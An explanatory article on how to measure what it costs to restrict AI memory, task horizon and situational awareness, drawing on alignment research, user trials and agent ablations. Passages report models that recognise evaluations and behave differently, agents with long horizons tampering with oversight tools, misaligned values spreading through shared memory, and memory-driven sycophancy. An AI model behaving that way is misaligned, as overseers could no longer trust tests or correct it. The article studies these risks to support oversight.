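# What it costs to restrict an AI capability at inference time or in training

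## Restricting a model in training or at run time, and what counts as a cost

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training it on large amounts of text. To turn the model into an assistant or an agent, the developer adds a scaffold, software that gives it tools, stored notes, instructions and a stopping rule. Most of this work aims to make the system more capable, but occasionally a developer wants it to lack a particular ability, because people could misuse that ability or because it makes the system harder to supervise.

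An inference-time restriction applies while a trained model is running. Examples are giving an assistant no stored memory, capping the number of steps an agent may take, reducing the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at one time) and filtering out certain requests. A developer builds a training-time restriction into the model's weights by leaving out data, changing the training objective or removing a skill afterwards.

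A developer who doesn't want an assistant to use notes on its user and its own past work can switch off the memory store or, more slowly, train the model to use notes poorly. Switching off the store leaves the model's skill with notes intact, so switching it back on restores the old system. A model trained to use notes poorly would do so even with a full store. Such a model is hypothetical, but training does affect skill with notes. *AutoMem* (2026) describes a separate model trained to manage an agent's notes. A redesigned scaffold had already raised the agent's progress through the survival game Crafter from 9% to 55%. The training then raised it to 59% and cut the number of notes written per search of the notes from 0.84 to 0.39, so the model checked its existing notes more often before adding to them. Training in the other direction could presumably weaken this habit of checking.

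### Reasons to withhold memory, long horizons and situational awareness

The familiar reason for restricting a model is to prevent misuse. Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, would also temporarily hold back certain abilities that weaken the methods people use to check and supervise models.

Memory is information that a system carries from one session or context window to a later one. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd (2025) argues that developers will certainly want it, since a person who couldn't learn anything new would be hard to employ. Herd worries that new beliefs change how a system applies its goals. An agent might conclude that the word "people" covers some AI systems and store that conclusion in memory, and its training to be helpful and harmless to people would then apply quite differently.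 The same memory also holds useful facts, such as which folder certain reports belong in. Herd doubts that anyone can neatly block harmful learning and keep the useful kind.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that auditors test a model before it has built up months of memories. A rare disposition could enter a shared memory store, pass to later copies of the model and become common, and no auditing budget would be large enough to reproduce that history beforehand. The essay calls the risk speculative. Its remedies include running copies without memory, deleting memory periodically and limiting context, which are all inference-time restrictions. But it expects regular audits, help from the AI itself and monitoring by a memoryless copy to deal with much of the risk with little loss of capability, which is an argument for watching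 memory more than for removing it.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) measured the harm from ordinary memory and found that every model tested took more unsafe actions with its own notes than with no memory. The rate of unsafe actions with notes ranged from about 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 0.05 for Claude Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. Switching memory off could therefore make one model much safer and another from the same developer only slightly safer.

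An agent's horizon is how long it can work on one task, measured in steps, tokens or time. In their paper on MONA, a Google DeepMind training method, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observe that a longer horizon lets an agent tamper with oversight tools, gives it more possible decisions and takes it into states less familiar to people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that horizons have doubled every seven months on average since 2019.

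Situational awareness, also called self-knowledge, is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Bengio and colleagues include information about the processes that can modify the system and about the setting in which it runs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a narrower definition from Berglund and colleagues (2023), in which the model knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or in use. Under either definition, situational awareness can make tests less reliable. An alignment evaluation puts a model in a simulated situation and uses its behaviour there to predict its behaviour in similar real ones. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), this inference could fail if the model recognises the test and acts on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports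 that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Situational awareness has no separate store that developers could switch off, and Bengio and colleagues describe research on whether developers can prevent it as still in its early stages.

Holding back a capability that erodes current oversight methods would give researchers time to test new ones. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which current methods could degrade. Those methods depend on features that today's systems happen to have, such as reasoning and memories in readable text. According to UK AISI's summary of the work, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing techniques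 largely work for current systems, and emerging ones are not mature enough to make up for their loss.

Developers can gain some of that time while giving up less. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes that agents keep their memories in natural language, so that people can read them, edit them and roll back updates. Farquhar and colleagues, whose method limits how far ahead training teaches an agent to plan, do not recommend it for today's systems. They accept that it may reduce performance and think present risks are too limited to justify that loss.

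### Measuring the cost

The usual name for that price is the alignment tax: the usefulness, money or time given up to make a system safer. For a single restriction and a single measure of performance P, on which higher is better, it comes to

cost = P(without the restriction) − P(with the restriction), all else equal.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax in nearly this way, as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the complexity of implementing a method, which burdens developers but doesn't show up in a difference between test scores.

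The cost of a restriction can depend on how good the restricted capability was, and it can be negative. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write lessons for themselves after each task and read them before the next. Across two memory systems, three models and three benchmarks, the agents averaged 55.5 with all their lessons and 54.1 with none, so removing the lessons lowered the average by 1.4 points. In the worst case, an agent scored 69.6 points lower with its lessons than without them, so banning memory would have had a negative cost. The paper also tested groups of lessons for their effect and gave agents whichever version did best in practice, which was sometimes no lessons at all. This raised the average to 66.9, which is 12.8 points above the same no-memory score.

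For the assistant with its memory switched off, the "all else equal" condition is easy to meet, though not quite automatic. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent, with and without memory, through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, covering the months before its collapse. Safety violations increased over time in the agent with memory, but also in the one without, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of the emails would have looked like an effect of memory, so the two agents need to be compared on the same messages.

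Al-Tawaha and colleagues froze the agent's memory at several stages of its growth and gave the agent the same requests at each stage, without letting it store anything new. For each request, they generated one answer with the retrieved memories and one without, using the same model and settings. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in the store. These violations became more frequent as routine memories accumulated, with no attacker involved. The same design can measure the cost of removing memory if one scores the paired answers for usefulness instead of safety. A single figure may not be enough, since losing a year's worth of notes is different from losing a nearly empty store.

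There is no such pairing for the model trained to use notes badly. Testing it with its note store full and then empty shows only how much the trained model gains from notes. To measure the cost of the training, the developer needs a matched training run, a second model trained in the same way except for the restriction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* doesn't need one because the safety training comes last and the earlier version of the model still exists. Comparing the two versions works for a skill removed at the end of training, though the difference also includes any other effects of the extra training. If the restriction is in the data for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, there is no earlier version to compare against.

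Researchers outside the companies often have to improvise a model for comparison. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) states that a rigorous comparison needs both the safety-trained model and a counterpart without safety training. Its main experiment covered four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and used copies with the refusal behaviour removed as the counterparts. These copies had been altered twice, first by safety training and then by the removal of refusals. They are reasonable substitutes for models that never had safety training, but not equivalent to them.

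The most obvious reason that matched runs are rare is that they are expensive. By a standard approximation, training takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use this formula and train on 100 tokens per parameter. Their largest models, with about a billion parameters, therefore take roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations each. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, computation grows with the square of the model's size, so a model with a hundred times the parameters takes ten thousand times the computation. A matched run requires that computation twice. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, notes that the cost of training at industrial scale rules out systematic ablations, which are experiments that remove one component, keep the rest fixed and measure the difference.

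Two runs may not be enough either, because changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, changes its scores. Allen-Zhu reports accuracy swings of 2 to 4% from such causes at 1.3 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations between runs of up to 2 points at a billion parameters. If each of two models carries that much noise, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2), which makes a true cost of 1 point hard to detect. Averaging three runs of each model reduces the standard deviation only to about 1.6. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes from single runs before repeating one recipe with only the seed changed. The variation was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark, and the paper now treats the repeated run as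 the control for all its other comparisons.

Other evidence suggests that averages over many tasks are steady enough to detect a loss of a point or two. *PolyPythias* (2025), an analysis of fifty pretraining runs, found performance largely stable across seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three unmodified models of 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tasks, and the benefit of the method under study was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On one grammar test in the same experiment, however, the measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Scores on a single task, where spillover into one neighbouring skill would show up, often vary too much to detect a loss that small.

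A developer who cannot afford to train a large matched pair can train a small one and hope that the result holds at larger scale. Magnusson and colleagues tested a similar approach with 25 training corpora. Ranking models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful, but *Signal and Noise* (2025) hypothesizes that rankings are more likely to change with scale when scores are close together or tests are noisy, and a well-made restriction is designed to keep the two models' scores close together on most tests.

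Small models can also hide the cost of a restriction, because they may lack the ability it would have reduced. Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of three people, stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the others' birth years. Models trained at academic scale could only guess. Working on long projects from one's own notes requires much more than that, so a matched pair of small models might show no difference on such work simply because neither can do it.

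### What the losses consist of

Experimenters most often measure cost as lost task success. For example, an assistant without memory asks again for a preference the user already gave, or starts a job over. Some of this loss is intended, since a developer who withholds memory means to give up what depends on it, but it is still a loss to the user.

Restrictions that filter requests have their own cost, which is that they block some harmless requests. A safety classifier, a smaller model that reads requests or outputs and stops those it flags, will make some mistakes at any useful setting. To soften these mistakes, some systems pass flagged requests to a less capable model as a fallback, so the user gets a poorer answer instead of a refusal.

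Extra computation and delay are easy to overlook because the model may still complete the task. Herd notes that a system that doesn't retain what it has worked out must spend time and computation working it out again, and might fail. For restrictions made in training, researchers measure compute slowdown, which is the training compute the restricted model used divided by the amount an unrestricted model needs to do equally well on a subject. A large slowdown is a success on the restricted subject but a cost on subjects the developer meant to keep.

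Spillover is a change in skills the restriction did not target. If the assistant trained to ignore its notes also became worse at reading a long contract, that would be spillover, and a developer who tested only its memory would miss it. The main reason to expect training-time restrictions to cost more is that they supposedly tend to spill over.

### Why training costs might spread

One reason for that expectation is that a single body of data teaches many skills. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from scraps of French in English documents. Material on an unwanted subject is scattered in the same way. Dropping every document that contains some of it will also remove much harmless text, while dropping only the obvious documents will leave the skill partly in place.

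The other reason is that skills share internal representations, the patterns of activity by which a model encodes what it reads. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) observes that the weights responsible for safe behaviour are not separate from those responsible for capability. Rathi and Radford, reviewing attempts to remove a skill after training, conclude that models are not organised in a way that suits precise removal. Weakening one ability by adjusting shared weights may also weaken others that depend on them.

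*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a coding agent to use memory. Agents that stored and read notes with ordinary shell commands, which the underlying model already knew from pretraining, learned to complete whole sequences of storing and retrieving. Agents given six special-purpose memory tools mostly produced malformed calls, which left little correct behavior to reinforce. In this case, skill with memory was largely skill with files. Training that discouraged a coding agent from saving and rereading its notes would therefore target the same commands it needs to save and reread code. Switching off a memory store at run time doesn't change the weights, so tasks that never use the store should be unaffected.

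The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. A precise training method may have very little effect on other capabilities. Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of pretraining data token by token instead of document by document. Their largest models scored around chance on two medical benchmarks, with no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests of the subjects they wanted to keep. Medicine may be easier to remove than memory or planning because a classifier can identify it by its distinctive vocabulary, whereas nearly any text about a person carrying out a project teaches something about planning.

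A crude inference-time restriction can also cause a lot of spillover, impairing abilities the developer did not mean to restrict, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Redwood Research counts shared codebases and workplace chat among the places where an agent's long-term memory may be stored. Blocking only the official memory store would leave these available, but blocking them all would prevent the agent from seeing its own earlier code. Herd points out that people use memory of particular events to organise large jobs and keep track of which parts they have finished, so restricting an agent's memory may also shorten its horizon, even if the developer did not intend that.

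### Cases that mix the two kinds

A safety classifier is trained, but it acts on requests and outputs without changing the main model's weights. It counts as an inference-time restriction because the developer can run the same model with and without it and compare the results. The same test applies to classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its text. The cost of the restriction includes training and running the classifier.

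Steering is harder to classify. The operator changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, to push its behaviour in some direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) weakened test-aware behaviour in this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier work on a model trained to add type hints (labels stating what kind of data a piece of code handles) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering the model toward "deployment" reduced the habit. Steering belongs with the inference-time restrictions because the operator can turn it off and recover the original model, which also makes its cost easy to measure. Yet it acts directly on the shared representations that are supposed to make the costs of training spread to other capabilities. If steering also turns out to do heavy damage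 to other capabilities, the cause would be interference with representations, whether in training or at run time.

Memory becomes a matter of training as well as run time once a system learns by updating its weights in use. Oxford AIGI notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The operator can stop such a system from learning anything further, which is an inference-time restriction, or go back to an earlier saved copy and lose everything useful it has learned since.

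A developer can restrict context length at run time or in training. If a finished model is capped at, say, 4,096 tokens, the developer can measure the cost by lifting the cap. If the model was trained on nothing longer than that, measuring the cost requires a matched run with longer training texts. Capping a long-context model can be a misleading substitute for training a short-context one. Allen-Zhu warns that models over-optimised for contexts of around 100,000 tokens may do worse at ordinary lengths, in which case the capped model would perform worse at 4,096 tokens than one trained for that length.

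## Randomised trials of memory limits with real users

The most direct way to measure what users lose from an inference-time restriction is to lift it for some of them and keep it for others. Companies call this an A/B test. They randomly assign users or sessions to two versions of a product and compare the results. Both versions can run on the same model, whereas testing a training-time restriction this way would require a matched training run.

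### How an A/B test of a limit works

The experimenter first decides whether to randomise sessions or users. Randomising sessions lets each person experience both versions, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. *Not Forgotten* (2026), a study of a robot head that remembers facts about people, similarly showed every participant both versions in random order. Randomising users keeps each person's experience consistent, which matters if the limit's effect builds up over weeks. The experimenter also chooses the outcome measure in advance, such as the share of sessions in which the user's task succeeds, and calculates how many sessions the test needs.

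Suppose a share p of sessions succeed and the experimenter wants to detect a difference of d. With n sessions in each arm (each version of the product), the measured difference has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, d must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d² sessions per arm.

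At a 50% success rate, detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes 1,600 sessions per arm, and detecting a change of 1 point takes 40,000. If the outcome is a rating, the number of sessions needed per arm is 16/d², where d is the change in standard deviations.

The formula treats sessions as independent, but sessions from the same person resemble each other, so a trial that randomises whole users needs a larger sample. With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1 between a user's sessions, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Detecting the 5-point change would then take about 4,600 sessions from about 230 users in each arm.

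Large companies can run trials big enough to detect very small effects. *SERM* (2026), a paper on a model that judges the relevance of search results, reports a statistically significant rise of 0.0359% in 14-day user retention. If that figure is in percentage points and about half of users return, the formula gives a required sample of roughly 31 million users per arm. Public trials of memory have had between a few dozen and a few thousand participants, so they can detect only much larger effects.

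### Extra memory for a diary companion

In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) gave 40 people an AI diary companion called Luke for four months. Luke ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Participants wrote to it about whatever they liked for at least an hour a month and rated each of the 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7.

The system randomly assigned each session to one of seven memory conditions. In the simplest, Luke received only a running summary of earlier conversations, at most 150 words long. Three conditions added the most important 10%, the most important 50% or all of the user's earlier messages, with Luke's replies. In the other three, the system searched one of those same pools of messages and added the ten that best matched the current conversation.

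The researchers also tested the seven set-ups on three existing benchmarks made up of direct questions about past conversations. Accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history. To analyse satisfaction, they dropped unrated sessions and 11 users, nine of whom had given nearly the same rating every time. That left 1,270 sessions from 29 people. Average satisfaction in every other set-up differed from the summary-only average by less than 0.06 standard deviations of a user's own ratings.

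| Memory added to the summary | Benchmark recall | Satisfaction (SD from user's own average) | Input tokens relative to summary only | Mean response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.7% | +0.02 | 1.0× | 1.93 s |
| Top 10% of messages | 40.4% | +0.05 | 2.9× | 2.00 s |
| Top 50% of messages | 65.9% | +0.02 | 11.9× | 2.52 s |
| All messages | 70.1% | −0.04 | 22.0× | 3.27 s |
| Search of top 10% | 40.6% | +0.04 | 2.3× | 2.03 s |
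| Search of top 50% | 61.0% | −0.04 | 2.5× | 2.03 s |
| Search of all messages | 63.7% | −0.02 | 2.1× | 2.13 s |

Limiting Luke to its summary would have cut input tokens by about 95% compared with the full history, with no detectable loss of satisfaction. The saving would also have grown over time, because input per session rose 5.8-fold between the first month and the fourth with the full history but stayed flat with the summary. The slower responses don't seem to have hidden a benefit of memory, since response time did not correlate with ratings.

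The trial rules out only fairly large effects. It had an 84.5% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations but only a 20.9% chance of detecting one of 0.10. Sumida and colleagues estimate that about 70 users would be enough to detect the smaller effect. The rule of thumb above gives a higher requirement of 1,600 sessions per condition, and the trial had between 170 and 207.

A more important limit, which Sumida and colleagues stress, is that every condition included the summary. The null result therefore applies only to memory beyond the summary. The summaries rarely held the details that the larger memories supplied. The researchers checked 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation, and the summary contained at least half of the relevant words in only one. Perhaps the gist is most of what a diary companion needs, but the trial had no condition without memory,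 so it can't show how much the gist helped.

### The few sessions in which memory mattered

The ratings were flat partly because people rarely called on Luke's memory. The researchers searched the transcripts for explicit signs of this, such as a user asking whether Luke remembered something, and confirmed 147 cases in about 3.5% of sessions. The true share is probably higher, because a user can rely on memory without mentioning it.

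Luke also made poor use of the memory it had. With the full history in its context, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts behind the 72 user-prompted moments, but its ordinary replies mentioned only 7.9% of those facts. When one user planned to relax to some music that Luke had recommended, Luke replied with general good wishes and named none of the artists, although the model could list them when asked. More memory didn't help. A judge model found that between 22% and 28% of replies showed some memory of the topic in every condition.

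Better memory software might change this. Mem0 and Letta, two widely used memory systems, raised that share to 58.3% and 56.9% with the same underlying model. However, the judge seems to give credit for phrases that merely sound like remembering, and no users rated these replies. If people do value them, a memory limit would be a greater loss in a product that uses memory well than it was for Luke.

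There is some evidence that they would. In the 48 rated sessions where a user referred to the past, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when Luke picked up the reference than when it didn't. But Luke picked it up in only 11 of these sessions, and which ones was not randomised. The 95% interval is 0.12 to 0.98 by one method, but under a more conservative test the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

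If memory caused the whole difference, turning all 37 failures into successes would have raised average satisfaction across the 1,270 sessions by about 0.016 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small takes some 60,000 sessions per condition, so a trial of this size could show no effect even if memory mattered a good deal in those 37 sessions.

### Trials with memory switched off

Two larger trials included people whose chatbot had no memory at all. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday about either personal matters or government policy. The researchers withheld earlier conversations from the chatbot for some participants, because they suspected that doing so might reduce emotional attachment. Withholding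 them had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. A loss of more than a few points on a 100-point scale would probably have been detectable, because the 95% intervals for another comparison in the trial, between chatbots that differed in warmth, extended only about 2 points either side.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. For a second, it received summaries of the earlier sessions, and for a third, a profile based on a questionnaire. People rated the chatbot with memory as much more personalised, but they did not find it more useful or competent, or feel closer to it.

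On the first day, when there was nothing yet to remember, people in the memory group were already less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may be because the chatbot with memory also received extra instructions on personalisation. Their trial therefore measured the combined effect of memory and those instructions. They also set a new topic each day, which gave the chatbot fewer chances to draw on its memory than it might have in ordinary use.

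In programming, by contrast, AI agents clearly did worse without memory. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, ran A/B tests of the notes its Copilot agents keep about each repository (a project's shared code store). Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For a second agent, which reviews code, 77% of the feedback on its comments was positive with memory and 75% without.

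GitHub reports p-values below 0.00001 for both results, but gives neither the sample sizes nor the unit it randomised. If the observations were independent, p-values that small would require at least about 900 proposed changes per arm in the first test and about 18,000 comments per arm in the second. If GitHub randomised whole users or repositories but analysed each change separately, the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate.

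The contrast with the chatbot trials makes sense because tasks in one repository share conventions, while one day's diary entry is less often essential to the next. In GitHub's example, a version number must match in three files, so a note from one task can prevent an error in a later one.

Less rigorous evidence also tends to favour memory in conversation. Zeppieri (2025), in *MMAG*, reports that after the language-learning app Heero introduced memory, four-week user retention rose by 20% and average conversation length by 30%. This compares the app before and after the change, not randomly assigned groups, so other changes during that time could have contributed. In the DeepMind trial, ratings of the chatbot's usefulness rose over the five days even when it had no memory, and without a control group such a rise could easily be credited to a new feature.

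Users' requests for more memory are also doubtful evidence of its value. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) was a field study of a stress-management chatbot that, for one group, remembered measurements from a wearable device. In that group, 40.7% praised the chatbot's memory or use of data, and both groups said they wanted it to remember more of their conversations. But in the two large trials, people whose chatbots had such memory rated them no more useful or helpful than people whose chatbots didn't.

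### When memory makes answers worse

A flat average may also hide benefits and harms that cancel out. In eight of Luke's rated sessions, it brought up an old topic at a bad moment, and satisfaction in those sessions averaged 0.48 standard deviations below the user's norm.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two such harms. One is leakage, in which a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. The other is sycophancy, in which a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively. The median model failed 53% of the leakage tests and 97% of the sycophancy tests. Disabling memory substantially reduced sycophancy.

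The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad, so the failure rates don't estimate how often memory does harm in ordinary use. The benchmark is more useful for measuring what happens as a developer tightens a memory limit, because it also includes 100 questions that a model needs memory to answer well.

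Pulipaka and colleagues let the model see only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut average leakage failures from 50% to 0% and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But failures on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the 60% threshold was close to having no memory. Using another model to choose the relevant memories was less restrictive. It reduced leakage failures to 31% and raised failures on questions that needed memory from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy failures barely changed.

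*HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 2,400 harmless requests with and without a history that contained something sensitive. In one case, a user wants ideas for a quiet Saturday that will help them feel like themselves again, and the overreaching answer mentions their support group and suggests reconnecting with the LGBTQ community. On a 100-point scale of unrequested use of personal history, all four models scored near zero without memory. With memory, one model scored between 8.9 and 26.6, depending on the memory system, and the others scored between 51.3 and 83.0. The researchers chose requests that a model could answer well without the sensitive facts, so the benchmark measures a benefit of restricting memory but not what users lose by it. Adding a single sentence urging restraint had a strong effect, which suggests that developers can avoid some of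 this harm without removing the memory.

### What the trials can miss

Most trials end before much memory accumulates. A five-day trial, for example, measures the loss of only four days' notes. *MemUse* ran for longer, but Luke updated its summary after every session in every condition. Each session therefore tested the effect of what Luke could read at the time, not the effect of never keeping a record.

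Memory in one arm can also affect results in the other. According to GitHub's documentation, users turn on Copilot's memory individually, but the agents store facts about a repository for the whole project. If the A/B test assigned individual users, a developer whose Copilot had no memory may have worked on code that a colleague's agent with memory had helped to write, which would shrink the measured difference. Assigning whole repositories to each arm avoids this but leaves fewer independent units.

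People also carry habits over, so someone who has learned that an assistant forgets may keep repeating themselves in sessions when it remembers. Repetition may be one drawback of a memory limit. When Luke's users often referred back to earlier topics, longer messages from them were associated with lower satisfaction. This is only a correlation, but it fits with people disliking having to explain things twice.

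A short trial can overstate or understate a feature's lasting effect because users are still new to it. Kirk and colleagues found that people initially rated a warm, friendly chatbot 11 points more engaging than a cold one, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. A one-day test would have overstated the lasting effect almost threefold. A memory feature might also become less appealing over time, or it might become more valuable as it stores more information.

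An average over all requests will understate how much a limit harms the people who most need the restricted ability. Jain (2025), in *Improving agent with semantic search*, describes an A/B test by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Both groups used the same model, but one group's agent lacked a tool for searching code by meaning. In laboratory tests designed around finding things in code, the tool improved accuracy by 12.5% on average. Among real users, it increased the amount of the agent's code that stayed in their projects by only 0.3% overall and 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. Jain attributes the smaller effect to the many requests that need no search. A memory limit could likewise have little effect on most sessions and a large effect on a few long projects. If those projects are worth much more than the typical session, an average over sessions will understate the loss.

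Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Over the full four weeks, Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the warmer chatbots 7.4 points more engaging than the colder ones, but only 0.2 points more helpful, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Sycophancy could widen this gap, since people may enjoy hearing an assistant agree with a belief it has remembered. A trial based on satisfaction would then overstate how much usefulness people lose when memory is removed. GitHub's merge rate measures useful work more directly, though developers can later regret merging code. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) notes that companies mostly care about long-term outcomes, which are difficult to predict from short-term ones even in experiments on people.

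### Limits on session length and steps

Companies also limit how long a conversation or an agent's task can run, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat in 2023. They could run clean tests of these limits but seldom publish results. Cursor's test also restricted an agent, but by withholding a tool rather than shortening its work. Most of the public evidence on agents' horizons comes from laboratory ablations.

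A step cap is easier to test than a memory limit in one respect. A company might stop some agents after 50 steps and let others continue. If neither the agents nor their users know about the cap, the two groups behave alike for the first 50 steps. The company can therefore limit the comparison to tasks that reached step 50.

Comparing only the tasks long enough to reach the cap can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose 5% of tasks are that long and the cap lowers their success rate from 60% to 40%. Across all tasks, the success rate falls by only 1 point, which would take about 40,000 tasks per arm to detect if half of all tasks succeed. Among the long tasks it falls by 20 points, which takes only 100 long tasks per arm to detect, or about 2,000 tasks of any length. This method fails once users learn about the cap, because they may start splitting large jobs into smaller ones. The company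 would then have to compare all the work that users got done, including the extra time they spent splitting it up.

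## Laboratory tests that cut an agent's memory, steps or token budget

An ablation runs an agent on the same benchmark tasks with and without a single limit, such as a cap on steps or an empty memory store. Anyone who can run the model can do one. No users take part, so the test measures how many tasks the agent completes but not how much people would miss the ability. The experimenter can, however, impose limits that paying customers would never accept and repeat each task as often as money allows.

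### How the comparison works

Because both versions attempt the same tasks, the experimenter can compare them task by task. Suppose that, out of N tasks, the agent solves b only without the limit and c only with it. The estimated drop in success rate is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/N. Tasks with the same outcome in both versions cancel out, which removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty.

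In *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a robot's memory system on 800 matched episodes in simulation. In one test, 123 episodes succeeded only with the original design and 28 only with the altered one. The original's success rate was therefore 11.9 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Ignoring the matching would raise the standard error to about 2.4 points.

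Chance still affects the result when the tasks are matched, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Zhang and colleagues also compared two runs of 2,400 episodes that should have behaved identically. About one outcome in eight changed, although the average moved by only 0.42 points. A changed result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a limit had an effect, and researchers need to average over many tasks or several attempts at each.

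### Performance against budget

How much performance an agent loses under a limit on steps or tokens depends on how tight the limit is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports performance at several levels of the model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons and acts. Anthropic ran the model on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks that an agent does from a command line, with five attempts at each task.

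The second-highest setting scored best, at 44.4%. The highest scored 43%, a difference Anthropic attributes to noise, so scores on these tasks had already levelled off. Compared with the best setting, the next lower one used 19% fewer output tokens and scored 39%, and the lowest used 64% fewer and scored 25%. With this many attempts, the difference between two settings has a standard error of up to about 3.6 points, so the 5.4-point loss could be partly chance, but the 19.4-point loss is too large to be explained by chance. The lowest setting kept 56% of the best score with 36% of the tokens, so the first tokens a developer cuts are the ones that add least to the score.

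An effort setting makes the model work more briefly throughout a task. A hard cap can stop the agent partway through, which may waste all the tokens it has used on that task. A cap would therefore probably reduce performance more than an effort setting that saved the same number of tokens.

UK AISI tested a much wider range of token budgets on its suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, and success rose steadily with the number of tokens allowed per task. For around 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. On public software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

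In the cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. For a budget of B tokens, the success rate over the tested range is then roughly

P(B) ≈ a + k log₂ B,

where k is the gain per doubling. Halving the budget costs k points whether the agent started with 2 million tokens or 20 million, and cutting it to a tenth costs about 3.3k. Between its lowest and best settings on FrontierBench, Opus 5 gained about 13 points per doubling of output tokens. AISI cautions that its samples are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the general shape is more reliable than any single point on it.

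Extra tokens eventually stop improving performance, and how soon depends on the task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a news article on the same research, reports that every model plateaued within the standard budget on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code, and helped little where feedback was missing or late. A token cap should therefore reduce performance more on programming than on medical questions.

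Performance on the longest tasks has not yet levelled off as token budgets grow. AISI built two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must attack through a long chain of actions. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%. AISI later reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

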